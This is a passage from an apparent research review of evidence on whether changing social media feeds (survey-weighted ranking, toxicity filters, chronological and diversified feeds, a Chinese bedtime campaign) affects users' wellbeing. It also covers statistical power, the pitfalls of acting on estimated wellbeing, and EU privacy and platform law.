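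If half of the 100,000 people were in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 SD. If only 5,000 were in the group without the change, which is plausible because companies prefer to keep such groups small, the effect would have to be about 0.04 SD for the same chance of detection. Either way, the change probably didn't improve wellbeing much, though a very small gain is possible. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

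YouTube reduced its reliance on clicks in stages. In 2012 it began to rank videos by a combination of clicks and watch time, which reduced clicks at first but eventually increased retention (the number of people who keep coming back). It later added a satisfaction measure from a large continuing survey. Arab News reports that YouTube used this measure to promote videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently, in order to avoid the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. Search Engine Journal quotes YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying the company is trying to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. YouTube has described how the system works, but there is little public evidence of how much difference the surveys made.

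Several platforms at the workshop had found that at least one of their survey models was related to long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in early 2024. Meta has since published some. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, tested a question about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and trained a model to predict the probability, p, that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely". They then adjusted the ranking score as follows:

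| Predicted probability | Change to the score |
|---|---|
| Above .76 | + α |
| From .38 to .76 | None |
| Below .38 | − β × (.38 − p) |

The constants α and β set the size of the adjustments. If β were 0.5, a video with a probability of .20 would lose 0.09 points and one with .30 would lose 0.04. Unlike a simple λv term, this formula doesn't change the order when the model's output is uncertain, which is sensible when predictions are weak.

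In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that two weeks is too short to show long-term value to users.

They also compared how much each of three survey questions helped predict whether someone would come back the next day. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83%, but adding "Was this video worth your time?" made no difference. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention would therefore drop the one closest to wellbeing.

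*Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization?* reports a larger effect on retention, also from Facebook Reels. People may watch dozens of short videos in a session, which makes it hard to tell which ones brought them back. The researchers used the peak–end rule, the finding that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. They identified the moments users were most likely to remember in each session, trained a model to predict retention from those moments, and added its predictions to the ranking formula. A long experiment found significant increases in daily users and total sessions, which the researchers value at about $555 million a year in revenue.

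Retention is probably a better proxy for wellbeing than time spent. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps returning is getting something of value. But real people also return out of habit or because their friends are there. Meta could check whether retention tracks wellbeing by asking users in its large experiments about their life satisfaction. If a test split 10 million users evenly into two groups and one in 20 answered, each group would supply 250,000 answers, enough to detect a difference of 0.01 SD.

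## What happens to users' wellbeing when feeds are changed?

Changing what people see in their feeds has not yet made them measurably happier. In a six-month trial on three platforms, five new ways of ranking posts had no detectable effect on wellbeing. In a smaller trial, people whose browsers hid toxic posts ended up somewhat more anxious and depressed than people who still saw them.

### How much does leaving a platform help?

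The effects of changing a feed can be compared with the effects of leaving a platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and their subjective wellbeing rose. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at 0.09 standard deviations and uses it as a benchmark for its own trial, described below.

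*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial that found a smaller gain. Before the 2020 presidential election, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users took part. The researchers offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The longer break improved the combined score on these three answers by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. The Instagram result could more easily be due to chance, since its p-value rises from .016 to .14 after correction for the number of outcomes in the study.

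On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, a rise of 0.06 SD is equivalent to six people in every 100 moving up one point while everyone else stays the same. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average psychological intervention improved people's emotional state by 0.27 SD.

People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The researchers conclude that the gains came mostly from the difference between using these platforms and other apps. This is mildly encouraging for feed designers, because if the harm comes from what people encounter on Facebook rather than from looking at a phone, a better feed might provide some of the gains without anyone having to leave.

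In principle, a better feed could improve a user's wellbeing more than leaving the platform would. Suppose unpleasant posts lower wellbeing by 0.10 SD and news from friends raises it by 0.04 SD. Leaving removes both, so wellbeing rises by 0.06 SD, whereas removing only the unpleasant posts would raise it by 0.10 SD. This assumes that no news from friends is unpleasant, which is not always true.

People who leave a platform also know they have left, and may report feeling better because they expect to. Trials can largely avoid this problem by altering a feed without telling people what changed.

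### How many people does a trial need?

Effects of this size are hard to see in a small trial. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. An effect has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For four trials in five to clear that bar, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total:

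d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.80² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

This is where the earlier formula for trials of personalised apps comes from. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 people per group (15.7 ÷ 0.0009), while 0.15 SD takes only about 700.

A trial needs fewer participants if researchers ask everyone the same questions beforehand and adjust for the answers, because much of the variation in the later answers was already there at the start. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, this adjustment multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − r², so a correlation of .7 roughly halves it.

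| Effect to detect | People per group, no baseline measure | People per group, baseline correlating at .7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 700 | 360 |
| 0.09 SD (leaving Facebook, 2018) | 1,900 | 990 |
| 0.06 SD (leaving Facebook, 2020) | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 8,900 |

These are the numbers of people who must finish the trial, so researchers have to recruit more. Multiplying a published trial's standard error by 2.80 gives the smallest effect that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting.

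### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 US users of Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. Three of the rankings had won a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two.

The team did not need the platforms' cooperation because participants installed a Chrome extension on their computers. When they opened one of the three sites, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others before they appeared. For the control group, the server returned the posts in their original order after the same half-second delay, so slower loading can't explain any difference between the groups.

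The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. The table shows the effect of each ranking in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less polarisation, lower wellbeing and worse experiences on the platforms. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Wellbeing | Experience |
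|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | +0.003 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.013 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.013 | −0.010 |
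| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.016 | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.003 | −0.038* |

Polarisation fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. The gap between the parties has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the fall reverses roughly two and a half years of growth.

The trial measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a short questionnaire about the past two weeks. People report how often they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had days full of things that interested them. These items cover recent mood and energy, so the trial did not measure life satisfaction directly.

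For all five rankings together, the standard error of the wellbeing estimate is 0.019, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.040 to +0.034 SD. This rules out an average gain as large as the one from leaving Facebook, at least for the changes the extension made, but not a gain of 0.03 SD. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.053 SD for the five rankings together, or about 0.08 SD for each ranking on its own. Stray and colleagues also found no clear differences in the wellbeing effect by party, race or sex.

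### How much of people's lives did the extension reach?

Many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The three surveys drew 16,823, then 5,700, then 3,739 responses. Of the 9,386, 53% answered at least one of the later two surveys, so the before-and-after comparison of wellbeing includes only about 5,000 people.

People in the control group were about as likely to answer as people with the new rankings (the difference was 0.3 percentage points), so dropout probably didn't bias the comparison. But it made the estimate less precise, and it means the result describes people who were willing to keep a research tool in their browser for months.

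The wellbeing result also covers less than six months of exposure. Two of the rankings started in early September and the other three in October, and the final survey took place in mid-January. More of the follow-up answers came from the survey just before the election, when the three later rankings had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit and one or two weeks on Facebook.

The biggest limitation is probably that the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, where the extension worked, but half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. If the extension reached a fifth of what people saw, and the effect on wellbeing is proportional to that share, changing the whole feed would have five times the effect and the interval would run from −0.20 to +0.17 SD. The trial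 is therefore good evidence that adjusting a few minutes of scrolling has little effect on wellbeing, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a platform changes its ranking for everyone.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives two more reasons to expect larger effects on polarisation if a platform adopted the rankings. Less polarised people share less polarising material, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write differently. Similar reactions could affect wellbeing, but a trial that alters a few thousand people's feeds can't measure them.

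### Why did people's experiences get worse?

The last column of the table comes from four questions about each platform. People said whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection there, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The decline of 0.038 SD is small, but unlike the fall in polarisation, it would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the trial's ten main outcomes.

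Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts the user had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed other posts to make room. Stray and colleagues suggest that people lost posts they valued, or found the news depressing and the challenges to their beliefs unpleasant. The team also admits that, unlike a platform, it had no real chance to test the rankings on users and refine them first.

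Losing familiar posts can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced political posts, yet users' experiences barely changed. Its replacements were posts that a language model judged valuable and interesting to both sides. The choice of replacements may matter as much as which posts are removed, although some of the difference between the rankings could be due to chance.

Across the five rankings, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. The researchers had designed these rankings for something other than engagement, so the increase on X suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize engagement.

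The researchers also tried to measure people's feelings while they were using the platform. Once a week, the extension put a question into the feed, sometimes asking whether reading the platform that day made the person feel angry, sad or disgusted. The new rankings had no clear effect on the answers, but there were only about 2,300 answers.

### Hiding toxic posts

One of the five rankings moved toxic posts down. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the Ranking Challenge, removed such posts. Their extension, which again ran only on desktop computers, scored every post and comment on Facebook, X and Reddit. It used a classifier that predicts what share of readers would call a post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. If the predicted share was above a third, the extension removed the post and left no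 gap in the feed.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The extension hid toxic posts for two of them, and for one of those two it used a slightly broader rule that also hid posts portraying opponents as inferior or less than human. It hid nothing for the third group. For the fourth, it hid posts at random, to check whether interrupting a feed bothers people regardless of which posts are missing. The recruitment adverts offered people a paid chance to improve their social media experience, without explaining what the extension did.

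Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the two control groups saw and 0.05% of what participants with the filter saw. After six weeks, participants answered standard questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression. These ask how often in the past two weeks a person has had symptoms such as worry, poor sleep or feeling like a failure.

Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25) among people with the toxicity filter, compared with the control groups. This is 0.7 points out of 21 on the anxiety questionnaire and 0.9 out of 24 on the depression questionnaire. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either kind rose by 12.1 percentage points, or by 9.3 points with the more common cut-off for the depression questionnaire.

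Hiding posts at random had no detectable effect on symptoms. Compared with hiding nothing, it changed them by −0.08 SD (standard error 0.08), which is if anything a slight improvement. The comparison with the toxicity filters is inexact, because they removed about 8% of all content and the random filter about 6%. Even so, missing posts in general don't seem to be the problem.

The result also persisted at twelve weeks, when the estimate was 0.13 SD, although fewer people answered by then. Users of the filter were no more likely than the control groups to say that their experience of social media had changed, so they probably weren't reacting to the idea of having their feeds censored.

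The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. Removing one post in 12 on a computer would have to change people's feelings about two and a half times as much as leaving Facebook did, and in the opposite direction. The trial enrolled 1,394 people but could analyse only the 664 who used the extension and completed the six-week survey. With a standard error of 0.051, an estimate had to be at least 0.10 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate would be at least double that. The real harm could therefore be much smaller than 0.15 SD.

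### Why would losing insults make anyone lonelier?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that toxic posts often provide social contact too. An angry post from a cousin about the election is unpleasant, but the reader also learns what the cousin cares about and that other people are following the same events. The feed can't separate the harmful content from the news of friends in this case, so a filter that hides the post removes both.

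Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD among people with the filter, more than any other outcome in the study. Anger and the fear of missing out hardly changed. People with the filter also compared themselves less favourably with others, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes. If the effect is real, it might mean that seeing people behave badly improves one's self-image.

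The effect on symptoms also varied with how people used social media:

| Group | Effect on symptoms |
|---|---|
| Mostly uses Facebook | 0.17 SD |
| Mostly uses X | 0.21 SD |
| Mostly uses Reddit | 0.01 SD |
| Democrats | 0.19 SD |
| Republicans | 0.16 SD |
| Independents | 0.03 SD |

Reddit organises discussion by topic, so users are less likely to know the people they read. The effect was also larger for people who got more of their feed from ordinary accounts like their own, rather than from public figures and organisations. The effect grew by 0.11 SD for each additional standard deviation in that share.

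Much of the political content that the filter hid came from the reader's own side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the reader's party, 11% favoured the other party, and the rest were unclear. The pattern on X was similar. These results fit the Twitter audit, in which users said they wanted posts that attacked their political opponents.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it. The loneliness figure comes from 171 people, who each answered once before and once after, because the researchers added the question too late for the first wave of participants to answer it at six weeks. When the first wave did answer, at twelve weeks, the difference was only 0.07 SD. Combining the two waves gives a difference of 0.21 SD.

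Depression could also have caused the loneliness, since people who become depressed often feel lonelier. The filter might have raised depression in some other way. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign anyone to have a feed full of friends or to be a Democrat. People with such feeds may differ in other ways that make them more sensitive to the filter.

A direct test would hide only friends' toxic posts for one group and only strangers' toxic posts for another. If the explanation is right, only the first group should become lonelier. In line with this explanation, the researchers suggest that platforms filter posts from ordinary users more lightly than posts from public figures, or cover toxic posts with a warning that the reader can click through.

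The trial also measured only the readers, not the people toxic posts attack. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress that protecting those people and preventing offline violence remain good reasons for moderation.

### Can both results be right?

The closest comparison is between hiding toxic posts and the Ranking Challenge's version that moved them down. Counting worse wellbeing as negative, the two estimates are −0.151 and +0.003 SD, a gap of 0.154. The standard error of the gap is

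√(0.051² + 0.027²) = 0.058

so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. If both changes had the same effect on the same outcome, luck would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 tries.

The effects might really differ for several reasons. Moving a post down is gentler than deleting it. In the Ranking Challenge, posts shifted by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50, so a user who kept scrolling would still find the cousin's angry post. That ranking also moved up posts with compassion or personal stories, which could make up for some lost contact. A weaker explanation is that one questionnaire asked mainly about good feelings and the other about symptoms. Both cover mood and sleep, and people who become more depressed would probably report feeling less cheerful.

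Chance probably still accounts for part of the gap, because a trial of 664 people can easily overstate an effect. If the two trials measured the same thing, the best combined estimate, weighting each by its precision, would be a decline of about 0.03 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.05. That result is compatible with no effect.

On this evidence, a platform shouldn't expect cleaning up feeds to make its users feel better, and it should check whether some feel worse. To find out whether deletion is the problem, researchers could run one trial that deletes toxic posts for one group, moves them down for another, and gives everyone the same questionnaires.

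### Chronological and diversified feeds

Neither of these trials included a question about life satisfaction. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked about it before and after their experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. As mentioned earlier, the algorithm moved political opinions to the right in this experiment.

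Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 SD. Neither this switch nor the reverse had a significant effect on subjective wellbeing.

The test had limited sensitivity. About three quarters of participants already used the algorithmic feed. Of these, roughly 1,900 kept it and 1,900 switched, enough to detect an effect of about 0.09 SD without a baseline measure. The rest were split into groups of about 600, enough to detect an effect of 0.16 SD. Adjusting for the baseline question makes somewhat smaller effects detectable. But some participants used X only a few times a month, and about 15% did not report using their assigned feed most of the time.

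Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers could control the entire algorithm. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly lower, and favoured constructive discussion.

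Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. Northwestern University reports no result for wellbeing, and enjoying an app is much narrower than feeling good about one's life.

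The different comparisons may explain why users had better experiences on Bluesky but worse ones in the Ranking Challenge. The Bluesky researchers built both the new feed and the engagement feed they compared it with, whereas the Ranking Challenge compared new rankings with feeds that Facebook, X and Reddit had spent years refining. An engagement ranking that a research team has just built is easier to improve on than one that a company has tuned with thousands of experiments.

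### Has anyone ranked posts by predicted life satisfaction?

None of these trials ranked posts with the aim of improving wellbeing. The Ranking Challenge selected posts for their likely effect on political hostility and knowledge of the news, the toxicity trial removed rude posts, the Bluesky team limited extreme users, and the X experiment compared two existing feeds. They all measured wellbeing or enjoyment as a possible side effect. The nearest attempt is still Facebook's move towards "meaningful social interactions", which used a proxy for wellbeing but made no measurable difference to wellbeing after six months.

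An independent team could run the missing trial with existing tools. The Ranking Challenge's extension can put posts in any order, so it could rank them by a prediction of which posts each person would call worth their time, or of how they would feel after a session. One control group would keep the platform's own order. Another would see posts randomly reordered by the same amount, a control like the random hiding in the toxicity trial. Everyone would rate their life satisfaction before and after the trial.

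Finding enough people would be the hard part. With a baseline measure, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 17,800 completed final surveys for just two groups. The Ranking Challenge screened more than 250,000 people to get 3,739 completed surveys, or about 68 people per survey. At that rate, the new trial would have to screen 1.2 million people. Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000 on recruitment and believe they used nearly all the capacity of the US market research industry for a few weeks.

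Changing more of each participant's feed would cost less than recruiting more participants. If a ranking that also worked on phones had twice the effect, the trial would need a quarter as many participants to detect it. Several members of the Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps. Bluesky's custom feeds also appear in its phone app, so a trial there could change most of what participants see.

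## What can go wrong when a system acts on estimated wellbeing?

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get users to bed earlier by showing them celebrities who told them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by about 15%, which is good evidence that a well-meant change to a recommender can backfire. Other dangers are supported more by reasoning than by experiments. A system can raise its survey scores without improving anyone's life, misclassify contented people as troubled, or keep basing its suggestions on what someone used to be like.

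### Better answers without better lives

Suppose a platform tunes its ranking system to raise the share of users who say they are satisfied with life. It has 1,000 users, 600 of them satisfied, and everyone answers the survey. A new version of the feed annoys 200 of the dissatisfied users so much that they leave. The next survey finds 600 satisfied users out of 800, so the score rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody feels any better. A company may end up with a version like this without intending to, if it tries many versions and keeps whichever scores best.

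To correct this, the platform should count everyone who was using the feed when the test began, including those who left, which brings the figure back to 60%. But people who have deleted an app rarely answer its emails, so the platform should also publish how many left.

A system can also raise its wellbeing scores without improving wellbeing by choosing when to ask users. If users call 40% of their sessions time well spent, an app that asks only after sessions ending with a message from a friend might get 60%. The platform can prevent this by choosing question times at random in advance. It should also hide those times from the ranking system, which could otherwise learn to show its best posts just before a question.

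A recommender system can raise life satisfaction scores by lowering people's expectations. One item on the Satisfaction With Life Scale is about how close people's lives are to their ideal, and scores on it can rise because their lives improve or because their ideal shrinks. For example, a woman in a dull job might rate her life at 4 out of 10. If her feed stops showing her people who retrained in their forties and starts showing her videos about accepting what you have, she might raise her rating to 6 but give up a plan to retrain that could have raised it to 8.

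Lower expectations aren't always a loss. A teenager who stops comparing himself with fitness models is probably better off. The survey answer is the same whether lower expectations help or harm the person, so a platform would need to ask about other things too, such as sleep, time with friends, and progress on goals the person named at the start.

The more versions a company tries, the more its best result will exaggerate. Suppose each version changes survey answers by w + e, where w is the real change in wellbeing and e is everything else that moves the answers, including luck. If the two are unrelated and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then on average

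real share of an apparent gain = variance of w ÷ (variance of w + variance of e)

Ranking changes rarely move wellbeing much, so the true effect, w, varies little between versions. If its standard deviation is 0.01 and that of the estimation error, e, is 0.03, about 10% of an estimated gain is real on average. A version that seems to raise wellbeing by 0.05 SD would then raise it by about 0.005 SD. Companies can guard against such overestimates by testing the winning version on new users, with a measure that the system was never tuned to improve.

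### A sleep campaign that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the Chinese experiment. The platform has over 400 million daily users, who typically spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. It asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, reminding viewers that it was late. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of users whenever they opened the app between 1 and 5 am. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

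Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2% of the others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, averaged over the whole boosted group, including users who never saw a reminder. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, a 2.18% rise is a little over two minutes a day.

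The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. Before it, the system had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that these users liked them. The boost showed them one such video, and they responded. The system used those responses as new information about their tastes and changed what it showed them next.

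The later recommendations fit this account fairly well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9% and the share about anime by 2.5%, while the share about books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity content already tended to see.

The rise in use appears to be real. Use did not change among people who never opened the app at night, and neither did viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not apply to. The published margins of error are too narrow, because they were calculated as if eight days from one user came from eight different people. Correcting this would make the standard errors at most about 2.8 times (√8) as large, and the effect on total use would still be more than four standard errors from zero.

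The explanation is less certain. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games did. The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are in that direction, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues accept that the videos may also have worked as advertising for the platform.

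The size of the effect is also puzzling. Among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% that week. That is a surprisingly large increase for one short video to cause, even allowing for what the recommender learned from it.

The experiment did not measure wellbeing. Users may have lost sleep, enjoyed better videos, or both.

A wellbeing-aware feed would run into the same problem every day. If it shows soothing videos to people it believes are sad, it collects data on what holds sad people's attention, and a ranking formula that rewards watch time will use those data. Designers could keep reactions to these videos out of the training data, or put the message outside the feed, for example on a screen that pauses the app, so the recommender has no viewing to learn from. Either way, they would need to spend months comparing users with a group that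 never got the intervention. Counting only how many people watched the reminders would have made the campaign look like a success.

Luo and colleagues also point out that a platform could use such campaigns deliberately to discover what else its users will watch. That would help a company that wants more engagement, but it makes the method an awkward way to help people use an app less.

### What does a wrong guess cost?

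If 100 of 1,000 users are struggling and 900 are not, a detector that classifies 70% of each group correctly will flag 70 of the struggling users and miss 30. It will also wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. Only about one in five of the 340 people it flags is struggling, because so many more users are fine.

A better detector helps, but it has to be much better:

| Right for both groups | Struggling people flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flagged people who are struggling |
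|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55 | 405 | 12% |
| 70% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The top row is the most realistic for a detector that uses location data alone. Müller and colleagues' depression model had an AUC of .57 among users of a mood-tracking app. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, it would be right about 55% of the time in each group. Of the people it flags, 12% would be struggling, compared with 10% of people picked at random.

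What people write online is not much more revealing. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* found that tweets had little power to predict an individual's mental health, and noted that such weak prediction is common in the field. Even adverse childhood experiences, which are well established as a correlate of mental health problems, predict them at age 18 with an AUC of only .58. The review *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* concludes that methods for predicting mental health need more work before they are reliable enough for clinical use.

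Whether to act on a flag depends on what the action does to each kind of person. With the 70% detector, acting is worthwhile if

70 × benefit to a struggling person > 270 × harm to someone who is fine

so the benefit has to be at least 3.9 times the harm. A discreet link to a helpline easily passes, since it hardly bothers anyone who doesn't need it. Removing all sad songs from someone's music app may not, because the 270 people who are fine lose music they like and the other 70 may have found it comforting. The benefit can also turn out to be negative, as it apparently did when researchers hid toxic posts.

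More intrusive actions need better evidence. Mediaweek reported in February 2026 that Instagram would notify parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Searches are much more direct evidence than movement or screen time, but a pupil writing an essay or worrying about a friend might search for the same terms. Many parents would accept a lot of false alarms to catch one real case, but a teenager whose home isn't safe might not.

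The safest way for a recommender to use a flag is probably to ask the user how they are doing. Suppose the app asks the 340 flagged users, and their answers correctly classify 80% of those who are struggling and 80% of those who are not, with errors unrelated to the detector's. The system would then help 56 people who are struggling and 54 who are not, but it would now miss 44 of the 100 struggling users. A company can avoid much of this error by offering the same help to everyone and letting people choose whether to use it.

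### Being held to an old profile

A recommender that relies on a personality score can produce evidence that seems to confirm the score. Suppose an app classifies a man as an introvert, so 90 of every 100 activities it suggests are quiet ones. He accepts half of each kind. His record then shows 45 quiet and five social activities, and a model that ignores what he was offered will estimate that he strongly prefers quiet activities.

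The app could avoid this mistake by comparing acceptance rates, which are 50% for both kinds of suggestion. But with only ten social suggestions, the rate for those has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so the app can't tell whether he likes company. To find out, it needs to keep making some suggestions that don't fit the profile. The Chinese platform seems to have had this problem before its campaign, if Luo and colleagues are right that it had overlooked that some users liked celebrities.

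People's personalities also change. If Big Five scores follow bell curves and correlate at .75 over ten years, roughly as in the Estonian data, someone who is now one standard deviation above average in extraversion has about a one in eight chance of being below average in ten years. An app that gives users a personality questionnaire only at sign-up will eventually have inaccurate scores for many of its long-standing users.

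Interests can change much faster. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and everyone moves on, but the feed may keep recommending content about the illness, because watch time can't reliably show that the interest came from worry.

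Outdated estimates matter more in a wellbeing-aware system than in an ordinary one. A system that has classified someone as anxious and keeps offering help with anxiety may remind them of a bad month they would rather forget. The obvious precaution is to let such estimates expire after a few weeks unless new evidence supports them or the user confirms them.

Matching recommendations less closely to personality reduces their benefit only slightly if personality hardly affects who benefits from which activity, as Kuper and colleagues found for leisure. But nobody knows how much harm close matching does. The Flourish trial, for example, lasted six weeks, which is too short to see whether people come to do a narrower range of things.

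### Privacy and the law

An estimate of someone's mood can reveal something they have told nobody, even when it comes from harmless-looking data such as step counts. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, a review of research on Twitter, lists three recurring concerns. Researchers often use people's posts without their knowledge or consent. They also share datasets that label individuals with suspected disorders, and others can apply a published model to people who were not in the original study.

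One research team built a classifier to screen for autism from Twitter posts, hoping to help communities with little access to diagnosis. In an *Addendum* to the study, the researchers explain that they deleted the data and models because they had not obtained explicit consent. They feared that insurers could use such a model to profile people, colleges to assess applicants, and governments to watch citizens. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* lists targeted advertising and workplace surveillance as other possible misuses.

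Three main European statutes restrict these uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data, including data on mental health, unless an exception applies. For a commercial app, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent, and a line in the terms of service is not enough to obtain it. Guesses about a person's health can count as health data too. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' orders were health data even though the customers were only probably buying the medicines for themselves.

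By that reasoning, a label such as "probably depressed" almost certainly counts. A prediction that someone would rate their life at 6 out of 10 is a less clear case, because people can be dissatisfied with their lives and still be healthy. But a company that uses low predicted satisfaction to decide who sees a helpline would have trouble arguing that the prediction is unrelated to health.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require the largest online platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A feed that adapts to a user's estimated mood relies on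 profiling, so a very large platform using one would have to offer an alternative. The DSA also bars platforms from using profiles based on health data to target adverts.

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers only systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban might cover an app that detected despair and used deceptive offers to draw people into gambling, but it would not cover a feed that openly moves calmer posts up. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Disability can include a long-term mental illness, but not a temporary low mood.

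On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA over design features that it considers addictive: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) adds that the Commission believed TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use.

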